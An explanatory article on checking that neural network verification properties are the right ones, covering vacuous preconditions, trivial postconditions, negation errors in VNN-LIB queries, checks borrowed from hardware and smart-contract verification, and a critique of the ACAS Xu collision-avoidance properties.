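# Checking that a neural network property is the right one to verify: expert review, mining from data, vacuity checks and realistic inputs

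## What a verifier proves, and four ways the property can be wrong

A neural network is a function from one list of numbers to another, with constants set by training on examples. Neural network verification tries to prove facts about such functions. Testing covers only the inputs someone chooses to run, while a verifier, the program that does the proving, covers every input in a region, even when there are infinitely many. Researchers have compared verifiers in a yearly contest since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists test problems on aircraft collision avoidance, traffic signs, power grids and medical chatbots.

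Before a verifier can start, somebody has to write down what it should prove. When Alan Turing proved a small program correct in 1949, he could compare it with the mathematical definition of the factorial. Albarghouthi (2021) points out in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* that no such definition exists for recognising a cat or translating English into Hindi, and that this is why people use neural networks for those tasks. People therefore settle for partial statements about what a network should or should not do, called properties or, in many papers, specifications.

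Most properties share one form. Write f for the network, P for a condition on its input and Q for a condition on its output. The property is then

for all x, P(x) ⇒ Q(f(x))

or in words, every input that meets the precondition P gives an output that meets the postcondition Q. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, add that both conditions are usually linear, for instance simple upper and lower bounds.

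Take a toy network that decides how hard a car should brake. It receives the distance d to the nearest object ahead, on a scale where 0 to 1 stands for 0 to 100 metres, and the car's speed v, on a scale where 0 to 1 stands for 0 to 50 metres per second. Its output is the braking force b = ReLU(v − d). ReLU, the rectified linear unit, is a standard building block of neural networks: it returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. An engineer wants the car to brake whenever it is close to something and moving fast, and writes:

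d ≤ 0.2 and v ≥ 0.4 imply b > 0

In ordinary units, the property requires braking within 20 metres of an object at speeds of 20 m/s or more. A person can check by hand that it holds. Under the precondition, v − d is at least 0.4 − 0.2, so b is at least 0.2.

### From property to query

Verifiers work by looking for a violation. A counterexample is an input that meets the precondition and breaks the postcondition, and the query is the question whether one exists, that is, whether some x satisfies P(x) and not Q(f(x)). The common language for queries is VNN-LIB, which got a formal definition in Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*. Apart from an opening line with the version number, the braking query looks like this:

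```
(declare-network brake
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))

(assert (>= X[0] 0.0))   ; distance d: from 0
(assert (<= X[0] 0.2))   ; to 20 metres
(assert (>= X[1] 0.4))   ; speed v: from 20 m/s
(assert (<= X[1] 1.0))   ; to 50 m/s
(assert (<= Y[0] 0.0))   ; the car does not brake
```

The last line, b ≤ 0, negates the engineer's requirement that b > 0. The query is satisfiable, or "sat", if at least one input makes all the assertions true together, and unsatisfiable, or "unsat", if no input does. Newcomers tend to read these labels backwards. Unsat means that no counterexample exists, so the verifier has proved the property, while sat means that the network violates it.

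To return unsat, the verifier also needs the network as a formula. Albarghouthi's textbook encodes a ReLU as a pair of if-then clauses, which here read "if v − d > 0 then b = v − d" and "if v − d ≤ 0 then b = 0". If v − d is positive, so is b, which contradicts the assertion b ≤ 0. If v − d is zero or negative, then v is no larger than d, which is impossible because the assertions require v to be at least 0.4 and d at most 0.2. Both branches contradict the assertions, so the result is unsat. A large network has two such branches at every ReLU, and the number of combinations makes verification take a lot of computation.

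Loosening the precondition to d ≤ 0.5 makes the query sat, because the input d = 0.5, v = 0.4 gives v − d = −0.1 and so b = 0. A verifier that reports sat also returns such an input, which anyone can check by running the network on it, as the VNN-COMP organisers do. From 2026 they allow no numerical tolerance on the input conditions, because enlarging the input region can turn an unsat problem into a sat one.

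The counterexample also gives the engineer a specific case to check the property against. A car at 20 m/s that brakes at 8 m/s² stops in 25 metres, and the car in the counterexample has 50, so perhaps the network is fine and the loosened property is too strict. An unsat answer gives the engineer no such case. Some verifiers, including Marabou, can produce a proof certificate that a separate program checks, but this only confirms the verifier's reasoning, and the property itself may still be wrong.

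Engineers use "verification" for checking whether the network meets the property and "validation" for checking whether the property is the right one. The VNN-COMP contest tests only verification. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer, whether or not the property is useful. In one of its benchmarks, TLL Verify Bench, the postcondition is an inequality with a random threshold and a random direction. Another, ml4acopf, uses real constraints on networks that predict operating points for a power grid, but its proposers tuned the size of the input disturbance and the permitted violation by testing whether a simple attack could easily find a counterexample. That is a sensible way to get hard problems for tools but a poor way to find out what a grid can tolerate. Albarghouthi, like some others in the field, thinks specifying the property is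 harder than verifying it.

### Local robustness and the other families

Cordeiro and colleagues sort properties into three families. One of these, geometric properties, depends on where data points lie, not on what the numbers mean. The best-known geometric property is local robustness, which is defined for a reference input, such as a picture of a handwritten 7, and a small number epsilon. The epsilon-ball around the picture is the set of all inputs that differ from it by at most epsilon in every coordinate. The network is locally robust there if it gives every input in the ball the same class. Albarghouthi's example uses images of 784 pixels, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and an epsilon of 0.1. For networks that output a quantity instead of a class, Cordeiro and colleagues use a more general version in which the output may change by at most a second small number, delta.

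In the braking case, the reference input is d = 0.1 and v = 0.5, with epsilon 0.05. The ball covers distances from 5 to 15 metres and speeds from 22.5 to 27.5 m/s. The output is 0.4 at the centre and ranges from 0.3 to 0.5 over the ball, so the property holds with delta 0.1. The property is generic, since writing it takes no knowledge of cars, and this is a large part of why robustness is the most studied property.

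Hyperproperties, the next family, cover all inputs instead of only those near the data. The standard example is global robustness, which requires any two close inputs to produce close outputs. Checking this requires comparing two runs of the same network, which the first version of VNN-LIB could not express without merging copies of the network by hand. Version 2.0 lets the author declare a second network equal to the first. Monotonicity also needs two runs. For the braking network, it would mean that a faster car at the same distance never brakes less, which holds because v − d rises with v.

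Domain-specific properties depend on what the inputs and outputs stand for, and usually consist of intervals on both. Examples are the engineer's braking property and the properties for ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. These properties leave the most room for mistakes, because the author has to express knowledge about the world as numbers with the right scale and direction. A robustness property cannot have an empty precondition if its reference input lies in the permitted range, because the ball around that input always contains it.

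### Spoiling the braking property

**An empty region.** Suppose the engineer also wants the car not to brake when it is crawling and the object is at least 20 metres away. The right property is "d ≥ 0.2 and v ≤ 0.1 imply b = 0", and the network satisfies it. But the engineer enters the distance in metres, as d ≥ 20. The query also limits the input to 0 ≤ d ≤ 1, so no value of d meets both conditions. The verifier returns unsat, as it would have for the right property.

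The cause is the meaning of "implies" in logic. Albarghouthi defines A ⇒ B as "not A, or B", so the implication is true whenever A is false. A property whose precondition no input meets is called vacuous, and it passes with any postcondition. The engineer could replace b = 0 with b > 0, or with b = 1000, and still get unsat. The same slip in the other direction is easier to notice. If the engineer types d ≤ 20 in the original property, the distance is no longer restricted at all. The verifier can then return a car 100 metres from the object at 20 m/s, and the engineer will see at once that something is wrong. A vacuity check detects the slip that produces unsat by giving the solver the precondition without the rest of the property.

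**A trivial demand.** Change one character of the original property:

d ≤ 0.2 and v ≥ 0.4 imply b ≥ 0

The property b ≥ 0 holds for every network that ends in a ReLU, because a ReLU never returns a negative number. That includes an untrained network and one that always outputs 0, which would never brake. The input region is full of ordinary driving, but it has no effect on the result. The mistake is easy to make because, as Cordeiro and colleagues complain, people who write VNN-LIB queries have to negate their properties by hand. To check b > 0, the last line of the query should be b ≤ 0. Someone who writes b < 0 there accidentally checks b ≥ 0 instead.

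A postcondition can be weak without being trivial. The original b > 0 would still hold if the network's output were divided by a thousand, though the car would hardly slow down. To expose a trivial postcondition, one can try to prove it without the precondition, or test the property on networks that ought to fail it.

**A region no car reaches.** Suppose the car's top speed is 40 m/s, which is 0.8 on the network's scale, and the property is "d ≤ 0.2 and v ≥ 0.9 imply b > 0". The property holds, since b is at least 0.7 throughout that region. The precondition is satisfiable, and the requirement on b is not trivial, because the network returns 0 on many other inputs. But the proof covers only speeds of 45 m/s and above, which the car cannot reach.

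Cordeiro and colleagues make the general point that there is no reason to require any particular behaviour outside the data manifold, meaning the inputs that a network will actually encounter in operation. In most cases nobody has a precise mathematical definition of the manifold, so authors commonly approximate it with small regions around training examples. Input regions can also include meaningless values. If a network has a yes/no input encoded as 0 or 1, the easy way to write the precondition is 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, but then the verifier also has to consider values such as 0.97.

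Unreachable inputs can also cause false alarms. The property "b never exceeds 0.8" fails on the braking network at d = 0, v = 1, and an engineer could spend hours on that counterexample before noticing that it describes a car at 50 m/s, a speed the car cannot reach. The property holds if the inputs are restricted to v ≤ 0.8. But a faulty speed sensor might report 0.95, and if the designers care about sensor faults, that region needs a property too. A solver cannot determine whether the region contains realistic inputs, but comparing it with recorded inputs or with a model of the data can show this.

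**A wrong demand.** The original property can require the car to brake when the gap ahead is growing. Suppose a van overtakes at 30 m/s while the car does 20 m/s, and for a moment the van is 20 metres ahead. Then d = 0.2 and v = 0.4, so the precondition holds and the property requires braking, although the gap is growing by 10 metres every second. The network does brake, with b = 0.2, and the verifier correctly returns unsat because the network does what the engineer asked. The region is not empty, the demand is not trivial and the input is an everyday event on a motorway. The engineer cannot repair the precondition, because the network receives no information about the van's speed.

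A better network would have a third input w for the object's speed, on the same scale as v, and might compute b = ReLU(v − w − d). For the van that gives ReLU(0.4 − 0.6 − 0.2) = 0, so the car does not brake. If a verifier checks the old property on this network, with w free to take any value, it returns sat, with the van as a possible counterexample. Review by people who know the task, or comparison with a trusted older program's behavior in the same situations, can catch a wrong requirement. If neither happens, the engineer may well conclude that the better network is broken. Cordeiro and colleagues describe training methods that turn a property into a loss function, the quantity that training tries to minimize. The engineer could use such a method to train the new network until it also brakes for the van.

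## Vacuity checks: from hardware design to neural network queries

When the engineer typed a distance of 20 instead of 0.2, the property passed because it covered no inputs. Chip designers ran into the same problem in the 1990s and developed most of the methods for catching it.

Their main tool is model checking. A program explores every possible behaviour of a circuit and either proves a formula about it or returns a run that breaks the formula. The standard example is a circuit that receives requests and hands out grants, with the specification "every request is eventually followed by a grant":

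G (req → F grant)

G stands for "at every moment" and F for "now or at some later moment". Suppose a wiring mistake keeps the request signal from ever rising. The formula then holds because there is never a request to answer, so the designer learns nothing about grants from the pass.

Beer and colleagues, at IBM's research laboratory in Haifa, reported in 1997 that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first formal runs of a new hardware design, and that these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of the environment (quoted by Ball and Kupferman in *Vacuity in Testing*). The 20% is one group's rule of thumb, and later authors are more cautious than "always". Purandare and Somenzi, in *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae*, write that vacuous properties "often" signal problems. Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, in *Vacuity in practice*,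 cite studies in which engineers did not regard every vacuity as a problem, and warn that users may wait a long time for results that don't interest them.

### Parts of a formula that do no work

Beer and colleagues' definition covers more than missing requests. A subformula is any part of a formula that is itself a formula, such as req or grant. A subformula does not affect the result in a given system if the system still satisfies the formula whatever replaces that subformula. A system satisfies a formula vacuously if at least one subformula does not affect the result. For example, the circuit without requests would still satisfy the formula if any other condition replaced "grant".

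Trying every replacement is impossible, but for a part that occurs only once, it is enough to try the one that makes the formula hardest to satisfy. In G (req → F grant), replacing grant with "false" gives G (req → false), which holds only if requests never occur. Replacing req with "true" gives G F grant, which holds only if grants keep coming even without requests. If the circuit satisfies either formula, the original pass was vacuous. Ball and Kupferman's general rule is to use "false" for a part under an even number of negations and "true" for a part under an odd number. Since "req → F grant" means "not req, or F grant", req is under one negation and grant is under none.

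The two replacements lead to different diagnoses. A circuit that never receives requests is probably broken, but one that continually issues grants in rotation may be working correctly. In the second case, reporting the vacuity may not be useful.

*LASA* (2025), a method for writing security properties for chips with language models, still uses almost the same test. It treats part of a formula as idle if replacing that part with "true" gives the same result as replacing it with "false". Formulas that contain the part more than once need a more general test, but Ball and Kupferman note that for linear temporal logic, the language of the formulas above, detecting vacuity is in the same complexity class as model checking.

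Some formulas are vacuous in any system, so one can find the fault before a system exists. Fisman, Kupferman and colleagues, in *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity*, call these inherently vacuous. One of their examples is

G (busy → F grant) ∧ G (¬busy → F grant)

or "if busy, a grant follows, and if not busy, a grant follows". This is a long way of writing G F grant, and the busy signal does no work. In their definition a formula is inherently vacuous if it is equivalent to the harder formula that results when one of its parts may take any value.

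They also consider a second definition, by which a formula is inherently vacuous if every system that satisfies it does so vacuously, and they prove that the two definitions are equivalent. Suppose that for each part of the formula there is some system that satisfies the formula and in which that part matters. These systems can be combined into one system with several starting points. The combined system satisfies the formula, and every part matters somewhere in it, so it does not satisfy the formula vacuously. Hence, if every system that satisfies the formula does so vacuously, there must be a single part that matters in none of them.

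This distinction also applies to neural networks. Whether requests occur depends on the circuit, but a network's inputs can take any value in their declared range, so whether d ≥ 20 and d ≤ 1 can both hold does not depend on the network. An empty input region is therefore an inherent vacuity, and an engineer can find it before training starts. The trivial demand b ≥ 0 is different, because the precondition makes no difference only for networks whose last step cannot return a negative number.

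### Replacing the assertion with "false"

Certora, a company whose prover checks smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain), has automated the test. A rule in its language has `require` lines (preconditions), then calls to the contract, then an `assert` line (the postcondition). Certora's *Checking Specifications* describes a vacuity check that appends `assert false` to each rule. No run can satisfy that assertion, so any run that reaches the end of the rule is a counterexample, and the prover should report a failure. If it reports a pass, no run reaches the end and the original assertion was never tested.

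The simplest example in Certora's *Rule Sanity Checks* requires both x > 2 and x < 1. The contradiction in another example is much harder to spot, because each line looks sensible and a reader has to know how the contract behaves. The rule deposits some money, transfers it to a recipient and asserts that the recipient's balance is positive. Both calls use the same transaction record, which includes the amount of currency sent. The deposit fails if that amount is zero and the transfer fails if it is not, so no run reaches the assertion.

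Certora offers further checks on the same principle. The tautology check removes the preconditions and tests whether the assertion still holds, as "the square of x is at least 0" does. The redundancy check looks for `require` lines that exclude nothing new, such as x > 2 after x > 3. Certora recommends starting with the basic mode, which runs the vacuity check and a check for trivial invariants, because the advanced mode flags some rules that aren't wrong.

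### Step 1: delete the output constraint

A network property has the same shape as the request-and-grant formula, P ⇒ Q, so it has the same two hardest replacements. Replacing Q with "false" means every output violates it, which reduces the query to P alone. Replacing P with "true" reduces the query to a search for any output that violates Q. Nobody seems to have published such a procedure for neural network queries. The steps below, the effort they take and the examples are therefore reasoned from the hardware and software checks, not drawn from reported experience.

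The emptiness check removes the output assertion, keeps the rest of the query and requires the answer "sat". For the original braking property (d ≤ 0.2 and v ≥ 0.4 imply b > 0), the solver can return d = 0.1 and v = 0.5. With d ≥ 20 it returns "unsat", which means that no input meets the precondition. Removing the assertion is also the only neat way to do this check in VNN-LIB 2.0. Roy and colleagues' grammar permits a query without output assertions, but their typing rules reject a comparison that contains no variable, so a query cannot include the equivalent of `assert false`.

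What the check costs depends on the shape of the region.

If the precondition is a box, with a lower and an upper bound on each input, checking that it is non-empty doesn't require a solver. The box is non-empty exactly when every lower bound is at most its upper bound, which a few lines of code can check. If the precondition is a choice between several boxes, each box needs its own check, because a single non-empty box makes the whole query satisfiable even if the others are empty.

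A region whose constraints combine inputs, called a polytope if all the constraints are linear, can be empty even when each input has sensible bounds. Suppose the engineer wants a property for objects 15 to 20 metres ahead that the car would reach within a quarter of a second. On the network's scales this is 0.15 ≤ d ≤ 0.2 and v ≥ 8d. Even at 15 metres the car would have to do 60 m/s, but the scale ends at 50, so the region is empty. Detecting this takes a linear program, a standard optimisation problem that ordinary software solves quickly even with thousands of inputs.

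Checking whether any input meets a precondition takes more computation when the precondition constrains hidden neurons or a second network. VNN-LIB 2.0 lets a query constrain values inside the network, so an engineer could write "the ReLU is on, v ≤ 0.1 and d ≥ 0.2". No input meets this, because the ReLU is on only when v exceeds d, but the conflict is not visible from the bounds alone. Deciding whether such a region is empty is itself a verification problem, in the worst case as hard as the original one. The same is true of preconditions that use a second network to express a concept such as "contains a stop sign". Retraining can also empty a region that used to contain inputs, so the check has to run again for each new version of the network.

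The 2026 verification contest included a benchmark of this type, LSNC-ReLU. As Ladner and colleagues describe it, the task concerns a controller for a small model drone and a trained function V, which gives each state of the drone a number that should fall as the drone settles. Each precondition is a randomly generated ring, c₁ < V(x) < c₂. If V takes no value between c₁ and c₂ for any permitted state, the ring is empty and the property passes vacuously, but one cannot tell whether a ring is empty from c₁ and c₂ alone.

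When the solver times out, the engineer can still show that the precondition is satisfiable by finding one input that meets it, either in a log or by random search. Failing to find one doesn't prove that the precondition is unsatisfiable, but it is a reason to suspect so.

Robustness properties often require each pixel to stay in the valid range, and this condition can make them vacuous. The limit on the perturbation cannot do so alone, because the ball around a reference input contains at least that input. The robustness specification that Cordeiro and colleagues give in Vehicle, a specification language, requires both a small perturbation and a perturbed image with all pixels between 0 and 1. If someone loads the images with brightness from 0 to 255, no small perturbation can bring a pixel at 200 into that range, so every image with such a pixel counts as robust for any network.

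VNN-LIB has no label for preconditions, which is a practical obstacle to vacuity checks. A query is a flat list of assertions, and the engineer has to remember which of them belong to the precondition P. Variable names are not a reliable guide. For example, in the contest's LinearizeNN benchmark the permitted output depends on the input, which the older format could not express, so the benchmark uses an added connection that copies the inputs into the network's output.

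### Step 2: try to prove the postcondition everywhere

The next check drops the precondition and keeps only the declared input range, here 0 to 1 for both inputs, and the negated postcondition. It corresponds to replacing req with "true" and to Certora's tautology check. For b > 0 the answer should be sat, and it is, because the network doesn't brake at d = 0.5 and v = 0.4. For the faulty version b ≥ 0 the answer is unsat, so the network satisfies the postcondition on every input in the range and the precondition makes no difference.

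Proving a property over the whole input range is usually harder than over a small region, but one violation is enough to show that a property is not vacuous. The braking network returns 0 whenever v ≤ d, which is half of all input pairs, so a few random inputs should find one. If random inputs produce no violation, it's worth running the verifier over the whole range.

An unsat answer does not always mean a mistake in the property. "The braking force never exceeds 1" should hold everywhere, so the right response is to delete the precondition and keep the stronger property. An unsat answer can also reveal a fault in the network. A faulty network that always returned 0.5 would satisfy b > 0 on the whole range, even if the property was a good one to check.

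### Step 3: drop the input constraints one at a time

A precondition can be necessary for a property to hold even when one of its constraints is redundant. In the original braking property, both constraints are necessary. Without d ≤ 0.2, the solver finds a counterexample with a car 100 metres away at 20 m/s, and without v ≥ 0.4 it finds one with a stationary car.

Now take a property against harsh braking at low speed: "d ≥ 0.2 and v ≤ 0.3 imply b ≤ 0.3". It holds, but it also holds without the distance constraint, because b never exceeds v. The engineer should ask why the constraint is there, and the likely answer is that the threshold is wrong. With the object at least 20 metres away, b is at most 0.1, so the threshold of 0.3 is three times too loose, perhaps because someone copied the speed limit into the wrong place.

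Overlapping constraints need care. If the original property contained both d ≤ 0.2 and d ≤ 0.21, dropping either one alone would leave a property that still holds, so both would look idle, but dropping both would make it fail. A check can avoid this by permanently removing each constraint it finds to be idle, then testing the next one against those that remain.

A box has two constraints per input, so a 784-pixel image would need up to 1,568 runs, and the results for single pixels would mean little. The step suits properties with a few meaningful inputs, where loosening a bound gradually can be more informative than dropping it. The braking property holds for any distance limit below 0.4, so at 20 m/s the network brakes for objects up to almost 40 metres ahead, twice the distance the property required.

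### Step 4: run the query on a broken network

The other three steps alter the property and keep the network, but one can also alter the network and keep the property. Ball and Kupferman describe how hardware researchers change a value in the circuit and check the specification again. If it still passes, the specification does not cover that part of the circuit. Tomb and Joshi (2025) apply the idea to ordinary software in *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification*. They count code as uncovered if one could replace it arbitrarily without making verification fail. Certora warns that its vacuity check is a poor measure of coverage and directs users to mutation testing, which deliberately introduces small faults.

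A trained network has no lines of code to alter in a meaningful way, so the natural counterpart is to replace the whole network with one that ought to fail. Here are four properties and five versions of the braking network:

| Network | d ≤ 0.2, v ≥ 0.4 ⇒ b > 0 | d ≤ 0.2, v ≥ 0.4 ⇒ b ≥ 0 | d ≥ 20, v ≤ 0.1 ⇒ b = 0 | d ≥ 0.2, v ≤ 0.1 ⇒ b = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As designed: ReLU(v − d) | holds | holds | holds | holds |
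| Never brakes: 0 | violated | holds | holds | holds |
| Inputs swapped: ReLU(d − v) | violated | holds | holds | violated |
| Output far too small: ReLU(v − d)/1000 | holds | holds | holds | holds |
| Always brakes: 0.5 | holds | holds | holds | violated |

The two faulty properties, in the middle columns, hold for every network. The two sound properties each miss some broken networks, but together they catch all except the one with the tiny output. Tightening the condition from b > 0 to b ≥ 0.1 catches that one too, and the intended network still passes because its output in that region is at least 0.2.

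An untrained network with random weights is the easiest substitute to make, but it is a poor one for robustness queries. A network that gives every image the same class is perfectly robust, and an untrained network may come close to that. The test works better if the query requires the correct class and includes images from several classes, because a constant answer is then wrong for most of them.

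A property can pass all four steps and still have one of the other two faults from the braking example. The property for cars at 45 m/s and above passes, although the car cannot go that fast. The original property also passes, although it requires braking for the van that is pulling away.

### The negation trap

Negating a property by hand, as VNN-LIB requires, is easy to get wrong when the postcondition has several parts. Take a classifier with three outputs and the demand "output 0 is the largest", or y₀ > y₁ and y₀ > y₂. The demand fails as soon as one of the comparisons fails. Its negation is therefore

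y₀ ≤ y₁ **or** y₀ ≤ y₂

The mistake is to flip the comparisons and keep the "and". In VNN-LIB one can make it without ever typing the word, because the solver has to satisfy all assertions together:

```
; wrong: finds only outputs where 0 is the smallest
(assert (<= Y[0] Y[1]))
(assert (<= Y[0] Y[2]))

; right: finds outputs where 1 or 2 ties with 0 or beats it
(assert (or (<= Y[0] Y[1]) (<= Y[0] Y[2])))
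```

Suppose the network returns (1, 2, 0) for some input in the region. Output 1 is the largest, so the property is false. But the wrong query also requires y₀ ≤ y₂, which fails because 1 > 0, so the solver rejects this input. If no other input makes output 0 the smallest of the three, the answer is unsat and the engineer believes the classifier is safe.

The error gets worse with more classes. If all orders of the outputs were equally likely, the wrong query would catch half of the violations with three classes, one in nine with ten handwritten digits, and one in 42 with the 43 classes of the German traffic sign data in the contest. In a robustness query the real proportion is probably much lower, since a small perturbation tends to put only the nearest rival class ahead of the correct one. The contest rules require benchmark authors to use the correct form, which is a disjunction over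 the other classes.

Ranges can also be negated incorrectly. The negation of 0.1 ≤ b ≤ 0.8 is "b < 0.1 or b > 0.8". If the query uses "and" instead, b must be both below 0.1 and above 0.8, which is impossible, so every network passes. The contest's cGAN benchmark has range postconditions. Its network generates a picture of a vehicle at a requested distance, and a second part of the network estimates the distance from the picture. That estimate must fall within a narrow range around the requested distance.

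The emptiness check misses both mistakes because the input region isn't empty. Trying to prove the postcondition everywhere catches the contradictory range, but may well miss the wrong "and" for the classifier, because output 0 is likely to be the lowest somewhere in the full input space. A simple test catches the wrong "and" without using the network. The user writes down a few output vectors, decides whether each one breaks the property, and checks that the query's output assertions agree. For the classifier, (2, 1, 0) should fail the assertions, while (1, 2, 0) and (0, 1, 2) should meet them.

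The trap remains in VNN-LIB 2.0, whose grammar has "and", "or" and the usual comparisons, but neither "not" nor "implies". Cordeiro and colleagues favour a higher-level language. They describe two, CAISAR and Vehicle, in which the user writes the property in its positive form, for instance that the score of the right label exceeds all others, and the software produces the query. This handles the negation but does not fix an empty precondition, which a correct compiler translates into an equally empty query.

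### Why a proof certificate doesn't help

A verifier may return unsat because of a bug, and proof certificates guard against that. Roy and colleagues present their formal definition of VNN-LIB as a step towards certificate checkers that are proven correct, and mention a proposal for a standard certificate format.

An empty query has a valid certificate, usually a very short one. The braking query with the wrong unit asserts d ≥ 20 and d ≤ 1. Subtracting one from the other gives the contradiction 0 ≥ 19, so the query has no solution. A checker will correctly confirm this argument, even though it involves neither the network nor the braking force.

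If a certificate reaches its contradiction without using the negated postcondition, the precondition must be empty, and a checker could flag this with very little extra computation. Fisman and colleagues list a related definition of vacuity from model checking, based on the proofs that a model checker produces. The check could miss some empty preconditions, because a verifier may use the postcondition in a roundabout proof even when it isn't needed. No network verifier seems to offer such a warning.

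### Vacuity in current network tools

There seems to be almost no work on vacuity in neural network verification, even in 2025 and 2026. The type system in VNN-LIB 2.0 catches errors like a wrong array size or a fractional constant for an integer input, but it accepts "distance at least 20.0" whatever the scale of the distance.

The contest's published rules on scoring and formats contain no test for empty regions either. A tool that returned unsat on an empty query would earn the usual 10 points for a proof. If another tool claimed a violation, it would have to produce a valid counterexample, which would be impossible. Some benchmark authors do remove easy instances. The group that built the ViT benchmark, for example, dropped those that a simple bounding method could prove. The aim was only to make the problems harder, but this would tend to remove trivially satisfied properties too.

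*Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper on the software that controls AI agents, reports that commercial hardware model checkers already run vacuity detection as a standard step after a property passes. It found nothing equivalent for the hand-written tests that decide whether an agent has finished its task. For network queries, a large part of the check would be easy to add. The 2026 contest had 3,618 instances, and for each one whose input region is a box, the emptiness check only has to compare the box's lower bounds with its upper bounds.

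## ACAS Xu: properties written by the engineers who built the system

The best-known hand-written properties concern ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system tracks one nearby aircraft, the intruder, and advises its own aircraft, the ownship, whether to turn. Its developers first stored the advice in a lookup table of more than 2 GB, which is a lot for certified flight hardware. They then trained neural networks to replace the table, and these take up less than 3 MB in total. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tested their verifier on a prototype of these networks and published a set of properties with the results.

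Each network receives five numbers:

- ρ, the distance to the intruder, from 0 to 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles)
- θ, the direction in which the intruder lies, in radians from −π to π, where 0 is dead ahead and positive angles are to the left
- ψ, the intruder's heading relative to the ownship's, on the same scale, where 0 means that both fly the same way and π or −π that they fly in opposite directions
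- the ownship's speed, from 100 to 1,200 feet per second
- the intruder's speed, from 0 to 1,200 feet per second

The network returns five scores, one for each advisory: clear of conflict (no turn needed), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3. The system picks the advisory with the lowest score. The previous advisory and the time τ until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation determine which network runs. There is one network for each combination of the five advisories and nine values of τ from 0 to 100 seconds, for a total of 45 networks with 300 ReLUs each.

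Later papers disagree on how many properties there were. The appendix to *Reluplex* defines ten, but Cordeiro and colleagues write that the engineers who designed the collision-avoidance software formulated nine. The properties are easy to miscount because *Reluplex* also has eight simple test formulas with nearly the same labels, and because the verifier ran out of time on property 7, which leaves nine with at least one definite result.

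The engineers probably did write the properties, although *Reluplex* doesn't say who wrote them. Two of its five authors, Kyle Julian and Mykel Kochenderfer, had also worked on compressing the ACAS Xu lookup table, and Katz, another of the five, co-wrote the later paper that credits the engineers. But *Reluplex* doesn't explain how the bounds were chosen, and it mentions no separate review of the properties.

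The first four properties apply to most or all of the networks. In the table, "clear" stands for the score of the clear-of-conflict advisory.

| Property | Situation | Requirement | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder at least 55,948 ft (17 km) away, in any direction; ownship at 1,145 ft/s or more, intruder at 60 ft/s or less | Clear is at most 1,500 | Proved for 41 networks, timeout on 4 |
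| 2 | Same as property 1 | Clear is not the highest score | Proved for 1 network, violated by 35 |
| 3 | Intruder 1,500 to 1,800 ft away, within 3.4° of dead ahead, ψ at least 3.10 radians (177.6°); ownship at 980 ft/s or more, intruder at 960 ft/s or more | Clear is not the lowest score | Proved for all 42 networks tested |
| 4 | Same position as property 3, ψ exactly 0; ownship at 1,000 ft/s or more, intruder at 700 to 800 ft/s | Clear is not the lowest score | Proved for all 42 networks tested |

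Properties 5 to 10 each apply to a single network. Reluplex proved four of them. Property 5 says the network advises a strong right turn when a near intruder approaches from the left, properties 6 and 10 say it advises "clear of conflict" when the intruder is distant, and property 9 says it advises a strong left turn for a nearby intruder even after a weak right advisory. Reluplex timed out on property 7, which forbids strong turns when the vertical separation is large, and found a violation of property 8.

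### Reviewing property 3

In words, Katz and colleagues' property 3 is that if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the ownship, the score for clear of conflict will not be minimal. A careful reviewer could still question this property, even though it sounds uncontroversial and held on every network they tried.

ACAS Xu advises the action with the lowest score, so when property 3 requires that the clear-of-conflict score is "not minimal", it requires the system to advise a turn. This is easy to get backwards because most classifiers pick the highest score. *Vehicle* (2022), an early paper on the Vehicle specification language, describes ACAS Xu as choosing the action with the highest confidence. Someone who wrote property 3 from that description would require that clear of conflict not have the highest score. A network that told the aircraft to fly straight at the intruder would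 then pass, because its clear-of-conflict score would be the lowest of the five.

The angles are in radians. A reader who took the 3.10 to be in degrees would think the property covered nearly every encounter in which the intruder's heading is to the left of the ownship's, when it covers only head-on ones.

At the distances in property 3, no advisory can prevent a near miss. The aircraft start at most 1,800 feet apart and approach each other at 1,940 ft/s or more, so they meet in less than a second. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022), which studies these networks together with the motion of the aircraft, assumes one advisory per second and counts a horizontal distance under 500 feet as a near mid-air collision if the aircraft have also lost vertical separation. A strong turn at 3 degrees per second moves the ownship about 22 feet sideways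 before they meet. To move 500 feet sideways, it would have to start turning more than four seconds before the meeting, when the intruder is still about 8,600 feet away.

The authors may not have meant Property 3 to prevent a collision. They say they wanted to show that the system gives no unnecessary turning advisories, that regions where it gives an alert contain no inconsistent ones, and that strong alerts do not appear when τ is high. Property 3 fits the second aim. Consistency is reasonable to check, but it is less than the wording suggests to a reader who has not divided the distance by the closing speed.

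Katz and colleagues tested property 3 on 42 of the 45 networks. They left out the three with clear of conflict as the previous advisory and a τ of 60, 80 or 100 seconds, and gave no reason. Presumably clear of conflict is the right answer for those three, since the aircraft will pass each other a minute or more before they reach the same height. But the same holds for the 12 networks with these values of τ and a turn as the previous advisory, and the property requires a turn from those. At constant speeds, the encounter is dangerous only when τ is about 0 or 1, which is the case for ten of the 42 networks. For the other 32, the property forbids clear of conflict even though it would do no harm.

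So the exclusions fit the networks' behaviour better than they fit any safety rule. According to the paper's discussion of property 2, the networks are strongly inclined to repeat the previous advisory, which would explain why those already turning still pass.

Katz and colleagues give the sixth value of τ as 40 seconds, while Bak and Tran give 50. The same three networks are excluded either way, but anyone writing a new property for the sixth value would need to find out which is correct.

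Two aircraft that fly in exactly opposite directions have a ψ of π or, equivalently, −π. The property requires ψ to be at least 3.10, so it covers intruders whose heading is up to 2.4° short of opposite on one side, but not the mirror-image encounters with ψ between −π and −3.10. Headings of 3.13 and −3.13 differ by only about 1.3°, but they lie at opposite ends of the network's input range, and a proof about one does not carry over to the other. The paper has no matching property for the other side. Properties 5, 6, 9 and 10 do include headings next to −π, but for different positions and with different requirements.

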